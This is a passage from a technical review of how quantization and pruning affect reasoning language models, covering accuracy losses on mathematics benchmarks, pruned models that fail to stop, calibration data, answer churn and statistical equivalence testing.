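| Distilled Qwen-32B | +0.1 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | −0.1 | −3.4 | −13.4 |
| Distilled Llama-70B | +0.4 | −2.6 | −7.2 |
| QwQ-32B | +0.2 | −1.6 | −5.2 |

"Everything" includes the activations, which are the values a model calculates as it runs, and the stored results for earlier tokens. The losses are negligible at 8 bits but serious at 3 bits, especially for the small models. The abstract also calls 4-bit weights lossless, but with this method only one model in the table meets the team's own definition, a loss of at most 1%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen at both 4 and 3 bits, so a larger model does not always lose less.

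Difficulty made a large difference. These are the accuracies before and after 3-bit quantization of the weights:

| Model | AIME | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B | 34.2% → 15.0% | 89.6% → 79.2% | 88.8% → 84.8% |
| Distilled Llama-70B | 59.2% → 42.5% | 96.0% → 92.0% | 94.1% → 93.5% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 55.8% → 47.5% | 94.6% → 94.0% | 93.9% → 92.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 58.3% | 96.0% → 95.6% | 96.3% → 95.9% |

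With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME, but tests on GSM8K and MATH-500 alone would suggest that the compression did no harm. Percentage points sometimes exaggerate the difference between benchmarks. Llama-70B lost four times as many points on AIME as on MATH-500, but its odds of a correct answer roughly halved on both.

The AIME scores are also noisy. They are consistent with a single run over 120 problems with random sampling, and QwQ-32B solved five more problems when the team stored its earlier results at 4 bits. Quantization is unlikely to have made it better at mathematics, so a difference of five problems can easily be chance. The 15-point loss is larger, at 18 problems.

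Liu and colleagues also conclude that quantization harms models trained with reinforcement learning more than distilled ones. With AWQ, the quantization method used in the tables, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME and the distilled Qwen-32B lost 10. With GPTQ, also at 3 bits, QwQ lost one problem and Qwen lost five. Because the result reverses with the quantization method, this comparison of two models can't support a general rule about training.

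Quantizing to 3 bits made the models' responses longer, most of all in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while moderate quantization did not. Pruning lengthens responses much more.

### Pruned models that never stop

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) examined how pruned reasoning models fail. Each model pruned with SparseGPT was given the problems from the two hardest levels of MATH-500 that its unpruned version had solved, and could use up to 16,384 tokens per response.

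| Model | Sparsity | Correct | Never finished | Finished, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 50% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 60% | 74.3% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 50% | 79.3% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 60% | 63.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |

Going from 50% to 60% sparsity cost the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 13.9 points, and 13.0 of those were responses that never finished. Wrong answers hardly increased. (Some would have occurred without pruning, since answers vary between runs.)

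At 60% sparsity, 41% of the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished MATH-500 responses had already stated the right answer, typically about 2,100 tokens in. The model then kept checking and repeating itself until it reached the token limit. It could still detect a good stopping point in the unpruned model's reasoning. When Nguyen's team gave it that reasoning up to the point where the unpruned model had stopped, it assigned a 92% probability to the marker that ends the reasoning. At 70% sparsity, this probability fell to 4%. When writing its own reasoning, the 60% model tended to get stuck repeating itself. After a paragraph that largely repeated an earlier one, the next paragraph was also a repeat 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the unpruned model.

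The team concludes that much of the loss occurs because the model fails to stop, not because it fails to reason. This explanation fits the MATH-500 results fairly well but not those on AIME 2025. When the researchers raised the limit to 65,536 tokens, the share of unfinished AIME responses from the 7-billion-parameter model at 50% sparsity fell from 42.5% to 12.5%, yet accuracy hardly changed. Nearly all of the additional finished responses, about 36 out of 120, must have been wrong, so on hard problems a model that doesn't stop has usually not found the answer.

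Most of the lost accuracy does not come back when pruned models are made to stop on time. Nguyen and colleagues compared the model's internal states in responses that ended with those in responses that looped, and added the difference to its states as it wrote. At 60% sparsity, this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share of finished MATH-500 responses from 80% to 89% and its accuracy from 67.6% to 72.5%. The unpruned model scored 88.4%, so the method recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. A simpler method that blocks repeated phrases raised the share of finished AIME responses from 39% to 70%, but accuracy fell from 26.7% to 25.0%.

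All six models in the study have at most 14 billion parameters and learned to reason from written examples. Larger models, or models trained with reinforcement learning, could behave differently.

### Calibrating on the model's own reasoning

Methods like SparseGPT choose which weights to remove by running the model on sample text, called calibration data, and keeping each layer's output as close as possible to the original. Suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs by the weights 0.5 and 0.2 and adds the results, and the method must remove one weight. If the inputs on web text are typically 1 and 0.1, removing the 0.2 changes the output by only 0.02, so the method removes it. But if the inputs are typically 0.1 and 2 while the model reasons, this is the wrong choice, because the removed weight would have contributed 0.4 to the output and the remaining one contributes only 0.05.

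The choice of calibration text can greatly affect a quantized model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3 bits, once calibrating on Wikipedia text and once on mathematical reasoning. The original model scored 84.4% on MATH-500, compared with 49.4% for the version calibrated on Wikipedia and 71.6% for the version calibrated on mathematical reasoning.

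Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, turned this into a pruning method called Reasoning-Aware Compression. The unpruned model first solves a set of mathematics or programming problems, writing up to 8,192 tokens for each. The pruning method then uses both the problems and this reasoning as calibration data. It needs no further training. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy at 50% sparsity with three kinds of calibration data, in percent:

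| Model | Unpruned | Web text | Problems only | Problems and own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 83.2 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 66.4 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 94.1 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 86.6 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| Distilled Llama-70B | 95.4 | 81.8 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.2 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |

The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so in the small models the gain over calibrating on web text is clearly real, as are most of the gains over calibrating on the problems alone. For Llama-70B, adding the model's own reasoning gains only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B have exactly the same accuracy (47.0%) and running time (274.5 minutes) after calibration on the problems alone, which is probably a copying error. The method's apparent 39-point advantage over that approach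 in Qwen3-8B is therefore unreliable.

Lucas and colleagues write that their method keeps up to 95% of the original accuracy at 50% sparsity. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model keeps 96% of its original accuracy on MATH-500 but only 76% on programming tasks, where its score fell from 37.4% to 28.3%. The smallest Qwen model keeps 80% of its original accuracy on MATH-500.

Better calibration data also shortens the responses. The 7-billion-parameter model took 23 minutes to complete MATH-500 before pruning, 135 minutes after pruning calibrated on web text, and 35 minutes after pruning calibrated on its own reasoning. Both pruned versions were slower because they generated more text, even though pruning is meant to reduce computation. A lower token limit reduces the slowdown. At 40% sparsity and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model calibrated on its own reasoning matched the original's running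 time and came within a point of its accuracy.

The method doesn't solve the stopping problem on hard mathematics. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to prune the same 7-billion-parameter model to 50% sparsity, only 32.5% of the model's responses to AIME 2025 problems finished within 16,384 tokens.

### Altered instructions, new numbers and missing facts

The four answer formats directly measure the effect of changed instructions, because only the instruction differs between them. Compression does more damage under some instructions than under others, which is the interaction a robustness test is meant to detect, though this result covers short answers and output templates. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, scores were among the quarter of measures that held up best under both noise and pruning for each of the four models Wang and Bagci tested, so the format results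 don't imply that compressed models generally ignore instructions. None of these studies redefined an operator. A damaged model might read a redefined plus sign as an ordinary one, since its errors drift towards familiar answers, but that is an inference from results on capitals and yes-or-no questions.

Sums with more numbers were more fragile under compression, but all the numbers had two digits, so the experiment didn't directly test larger ones. The loss of rare facts probably doesn't affect renumbered problems, because the numbers are in the prompt, as were the codes whose frequency hardly mattered. Small answer margins are a more plausible reason for compression to affect these problems. If larger numbers reduce the full-size model's margin on each digit, compression should lower accuracy more on variants with larger numbers than on their base problems. Researchers could check whether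 the margins are smaller without compressing anything, by measuring them on GSM-Symbolic's originals and variants.

There is somewhat better evidence that compression especially hurts performance on variants with added steps, since Liu and colleagues found that quantization did the most damage on AIME, the hardest of three mathematics benchmarks. But AIME differs from GSM8K in much more than the number of steps, and they did not add steps to the same problem while holding everything else fixed.

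None of these four studies measured how compressed models handle missing facts, so the direct evidence is still limited to the few compressed models that Srivastava and colleagues ran on GSM-Plus. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about two and a half times as much when a fact was missing, so a pruned model that already often fails to stop might run to its token limit on many incomplete problems. A test of compressed models should count such responses separately, because they are neither answers nor abstentions.

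Reasoning-Aware Compression could make abstention worse. Lucas and colleagues calibrated it on ordinary mathematics and programming problems, which presumably contain few examples of a model noticing a gap and declining to answer. It also reproduced the original model's internal states slightly less accurately while the model read the prompt than calibration on the problems alone did. A changed instruction or missing number would appear in the prompt, but it is unknown whether this difference affects answers. Adding incomplete problems and the model's correct abstentions to the calibration data would be an easy test of whether pruning can preserve abstention.

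## Whether a compressed model can be called equivalent to the original

Developers usually defend a compressed model by showing that its benchmark accuracy is within about a point of the original's. This doesn't establish equivalence, because the two models may solve different problems and the benchmark may be too small to rule out a larger loss. In August 2026, Singh examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found none for which the largest negligible difference had been stated in advance. The study is a single-author preprint, and its formula underestimates the sample size needed for the claim it is meant to support, but readers can check most of the argument by hand.

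### Equal accuracy with different answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the flip rate, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It is the same measure as churn. They quantized Llama 2 and Yi chat models in six ways, and accuracy on seven tasks stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, which they ran only on large models, 12% to 30% of answers flipped in the 8-bit and 4-bit copies.

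Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising. On a question with four options, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but changing a wrong answer makes it right only if the new choice is the correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the original model's greater confidence when it is right. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model's preferred option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when the model was right, and by only 0.43 when it was wrong. Its 4-bit copy therefore changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original gets 60 of 100 questions right, the copy loses three of those and changes about five wrong answers, of which perhaps two become right. Accuracy falls by one point, although five answers have switched between right and wrong.

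Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculate how much two models with the same accuracy can differ in which questions they answer correctly. If both models score 60%, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so churn, the share that only one of them answers correctly, can be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

Dutta and colleagues argue that churn matters because a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original. They also found that compressed models with high churn did worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations rated by GPT-4. But heavier compression could raise churn and lower quality separately, so this doesn't show that churn itself is harmful. If a compressed model gains as many right answers as it loses, someone who asks it a single question is as likely to get a right answer as before.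 But a company that has tested the original on its own cases is worse off, because some of those results no longer hold for the compressed model.

Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip without compression, as their repeated runs of Llama-3.1 8B showed, so a churn figure means little without a rerun of the original model for comparison. That comparison matters even more for reasoning models, for which they cite accuracy changes of up to 9% from optimisations that should be harmless. They also reject the idea that a loss below 2 points is negligible and that accuracy is therefore uninformative. Using a paired test on enough questions, they traced a loss of 0.79 points to quantization (p ≈ 0.00002).

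Churn also doesn't show whether a copy got better or worse. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) studied a related measure, KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to each token. Across 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, higher divergence went with lower benchmark scores (correlation of −0.72). Among the copies closest to the original, that correlation was zero, although divergence still closely tracked how often the answers differed (0.94). Such measures can identify badly damaged copies, but they can't replace an accuracy test when the copies are all fairly good.

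### 1,707 comparisons and 16 claims

Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons to find out how common hidden churn is. Each compares a model with its compressed copy on one task, and the models range from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters.

| Source | Comparisons | Median churn | Median net difference | Equivalent within 2 points | Significantly different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community copies of 2023-era models | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points | 4.9% | 26.5% |
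| One company's copies of Llama 3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points | 17.2% | 6.1% |

Overall, median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net difference of 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, the compressed model and the original each correctly answered 34 questions that the other got wrong.

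The factor of five depends on the size of the test. About three-quarters of the comparisons come from MMLU, which Singh split into its 57 subjects, many of them with few questions. With 198 questions, 12% churn and no true difference in accuracy, chance alone would produce a net difference of more than 1.7 points about half the time. On larger tests this noise would shrink while churn stayed the same, so this factor would often be higher. Only 24 of the comparisons use GSM8K, so they provide little evidence about mathematics in particular.

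The last two columns of the table are more informative. About 71% of all comparisons showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. The newer compressed copies change far fewer answers, but for most of them, the tests still couldn't show whether they were equivalent to the originals.

The 16 claims come from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, including the papers that introduced GPTQ, AWQ and SparseGPT. Ten use only words such as "negligible", and six quote a measured result. None had an equivalence margin set beforehand. None came with the item-by-item answers that outsiders need to run a paired test on the tasks in question, though three came with such answers for other tasks.

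Of the 16 claims in the audit, ten were tested on enough questions for a margin of 2 points by Singh's formula. The GPTQ paper fell slightly short, with 1,838 questions against a requirement of 2,010. The sources for the other five claims reported too little to assess or used a measure with no right and wrong answers. The audit does not show that any of the claims are false. Its verdicts on test size are less certain than its finding about missing margins, because no source reported its churn. Singh borrowed values from similar comparisons, and for two pruning papers the closest available comparisons involved quantized models. Most of the large question counts also pool several benchmarks, and a pooled average can stay within 2 points while one task gets much worse, as happened to the 8-bit Llama-3.1-70B on incomplete problems.

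Language-model sessions extracted the details of each claim, and Singh resolved their disagreements without a second human reader. An earlier version of the audit reported that four claims had too few questions. Singh withdrew that count after realising that it used each paper's own measured loss as the margin.

### Failing to find a difference

Singh also compressed Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested five pairs of copies on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The GPTQ copies averaged 74.28% and the AWQ copies 73.70%, a difference of 0.58 points. But within each pair, on average, the GPTQ copy solved 9.1% of the problems that the AWQ copy missed, as a share of all problems, and the AWQ copy solved 8.5% that the GPTQ copy missed.

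Suppose a single run gave 91 losses and 85 gains. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.7, so there is no evidence of a difference. That doesn't show the models are equivalent, because a test with ten problems would probably find no significant difference even if the compressed model were 20 points worse.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin m in advance, assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and asks whether the data rule this out. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. As *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets out, it tries to reject two hypotheses about the true difference Δ:

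Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ +m

Let m be the largest difference between the models that still counts as negligible. The models count as equivalent only if the data reject two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the difference is −m or lower, and that it is +m or higher. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −m and +m.

In the example, the difference is −0.6 points, with a standard error of about √(0.176/1,000), or 1.33 points. With a 2-point margin, the difference is 1.4 points (1.06 standard errors) above the lower limit and 2.6 points (1.96 standard errors) below the upper one. Both distances must exceed 1.645 standard errors to show equivalence. The data therefore rule out that AWQ is 2 points better, but not that it is 2 points worse. Equivalently, the 90% interval, from −2.8 to +1.6, extends below −2. The same data would pass with a 3-point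 margin, so researchers must fix the margin before they see the result.

Two sets of results can also be both significantly different and equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, reports significant differences between the two languages for four models. The largest was 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's declared equivalence margin of 10. Readers may consider 10 points far too generous, but because the margin is stated, they can see what the claim of equivalence means.

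*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a quantized model "task-lossless" if its accuracy is preserved within sampling variance. Taken literally, this definition is easier to meet on a smaller benchmark, because the sampling variance is larger. The paper's stricter standard requires the model's whole output distribution to be practically indistinguishable from the original's. A smaller benchmark doesn't make that standard easier to meet in the same way, but "practically indistinguishable" still needs a numerical threshold.

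### How many problems a claim needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of problems needed, where p is churn and m is the margin, both written as fractions:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)²

The sample-size formula doesn't include the difficulty of the problems. At the median churn of 12% and a margin of 2 points, the required sample size is 1,855. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple that number. Treating the two runs as independent samples would raise the requirement at the 2-point margin to about 7,700.

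Singh intends 0.842 to give two equally accurate models an 80% chance of passing, but this is the chance of passing each one-sided test, and the models must pass both. The measured difference will be too low to pass 20% of the time and too high another 20%, so the chance of passing both is only 60%. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the required sample size from 1,855 to about 2,570.

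The original formula is correct for the narrower claim that the copy is at most 2 points worse, because this claim needs only one of the two tests. Most users probably care more about this claim than about equivalence, since few would object to a better copy. The correction makes little difference to the audit. Ten claims still have enough questions, but the GPTQ paper now has too few even if churn is fairly low (at the lower quartile of the similar comparisons).

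Turned around, the formula gives the smallest margin that a benchmark can support with an 80% chance of passing. These are the margins at 12% churn:

| Problems | Example | "At most this much worse" | "Equivalent within" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One year of AIME | 15.7 points | 18.5 points |
| 40 | A set of altered questions in Math-RoB | 13.6 | 16.0 |
| 100 | The base problems in GSM-Symbolic | 8.6 | 10.1 |
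| 279 | Each set of variants in MATH-Perturb | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 500 | MATH-500 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 1,319 | The GSM8K test set | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The smallest margin that 40 questions can support is therefore about 14 points, and for 100 questions it is about 9. The figures for the smallest sets are rough, because at 12% churn fewer than five of 40 answers would change. All these figures assume that compression does no harm. If the compressed model is 1 point worse, a 2-point margin leaves only 1 point to spare, and the number of problems needed rises to about 7,420.

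Churn varies too much to assume 12% for a new model. In Singh's GSM8K comparisons, the median churn was 7.7% and the upper quartile was 19.8%. By the original formula, these rates require 1,184 and 3,068 problems respectively. The worst case that Dutta and colleagues observed was 30%, which requires about 4,640 problems. Running both models on a few hundred problems first would give a usable estimate of churn.

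Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, which let them remove almost half of MMLU-Pro. This works for detecting a loss, but it changes what the margin means. If half the questions are dropped and hardly any of them would have flipped, a 2-point difference on the full set becomes about 4 points on the rest.

### Calibration samples and extraction rules

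The formula covers only the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The text used to calibrate the compressed copy and the settings used to score it can also change the result.

GPTQ and AWQ both use calibration text, and Liu and colleagues showed that the kind of text can matter a great deal. Singh kept the source fixed, a collection of web pages called C4, and drew five random samples of 128 passages each. Both methods received the same passages. Across four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, the better method changed with the sample in five of the eight cases. Here is GPTQ's lead over AWQ in two of them, in points:

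| Model and benchmark | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 |

Reversals are likely when two methods are about equally good. If the winner in each sample were random, five samples would include at least one reversal about 94% of the time. On GSM8K, each difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the reversals for Qwen2.5-7B could be due to chance. On MMLU, however, which has 14,042 questions, the standard error is below 0.4 points, far too small to explain a swing from −4.7 to +1.8.

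Variation in a single method's accuracy matters more for claims of equivalence. GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B differed by up to 6.4 points on MMLU depending on the sample used to make them, so one copy could pass a test with a 2-point margin while another failed. A developer who releases one file can test that file, but a claim about the method requires testing copies made from several samples. Singh used five samples and doesn't claim that five are enough.

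The extraction rule had an even larger effect. Singh's change of rule raised the GSM8K score of an uncompressed Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.232 to 0.566. The stricter rule expected a bare number after the answer marker, so it rejected "$18". It discarded 617 of 1,000 responses, and more than half of those discarded contained the right answer.

Scoring both models by the same rule doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If compression makes a model write the dollar sign more often, its strict score falls even though its mathematics is unchanged. This is plausible because Wang and Bagci found that compressed models often break an answer template while still giving the right answer.

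A comparison can't isolate the effect of compression if the original and the compressed copy run with different settings. One such setting is the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's message from the model's reply. When Singh turned it off for an uncompressed model on 200 GSM8K problems, 32% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Replacing the model with a quantized copy changed 28.7%, averaged over ten copies. Both figures come from one small model, and larger models may be less sensitive.

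### What a robustness claim has to report

Singh proposes that anyone making a claim about a compressed model should state a margin, run a paired test at that margin, report churn alongside the net difference, compare the number of items with the number required, and provide the item-by-item answers. These rules cover one comparison on one benchmark, so a claim about robustness needs to meet them on both the base problems and the variants.

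The quantity to test is the interaction, which is how much more compression lowers accuracy on variants than on base problems. It is harder to measure than a single difference because it combines the noise of two differences. If churn is 12% on both sets and the changes are unrelated, p in the formula becomes 0.24. Showing that the extra loss is at most 2 points then takes about 3,710 base problems with one variant each. The whole GSM8K test set would support a margin of about 3.4 points. Fewer problems are needed if the same ones tend to change in both forms. Adding variants of each base problem also helps, but the analysis must keep each base problem and its variants together, as Długosz and colleagues did.

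A small interaction isn't enough to call a compressed model equivalent to the full-size one, since a model that loses 10 points on both the original questions and the variants has an interaction of zero. The loss on the variants must also fall within a set margin.

Changed instructions, changed numbers and missing facts each need a separate test, because a compressed model can fail one and still have a good average. Claiming that it passes all three requires no correction for multiple testing, but it is less likely to pass all three than any one. If a harmless copy has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it will pass all three only about 51% of the time. To show a loss of at most 2 points at 12% churn, each test needs 1,855 problems for an 80% chance of passing that test, and about 2,900 for an 80% chance of passing all three.

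In tests of missing facts, the original and compressed models have to be compared on two rates instead of accuracy: how often they correctly abstain on unsolvable problems and how often they needlessly refuse solvable ones. The equivalence margins for the two rates can differ, since an unsupported answer may do more harm than a needless refusal. Responses that reach the token limit also need to be counted separately.

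The remaining details allow a reader to judge what the tests measured:

| What to report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Margins, with the date on which the team set them | Whether the team chose them before seeing the results |
| Answers lost and gained, for each perturbation | How much changed and in which direction |
| A second run of the original model | How much churn occurs without compression |
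| Number of calibration samples | Whether the claim covers a method or only one file |
| Extraction rule, prompt format and token limit | Whether scoring or formatting could explain a difference |
| Every response, with its problem and score | Whether the paired tests give the reported results |

Singh estimates that the scored answers for a benchmark of a few thousand items take up a few megabytes, so they are easy to publish. Anyone with the file can repeat the tests using their own margin.
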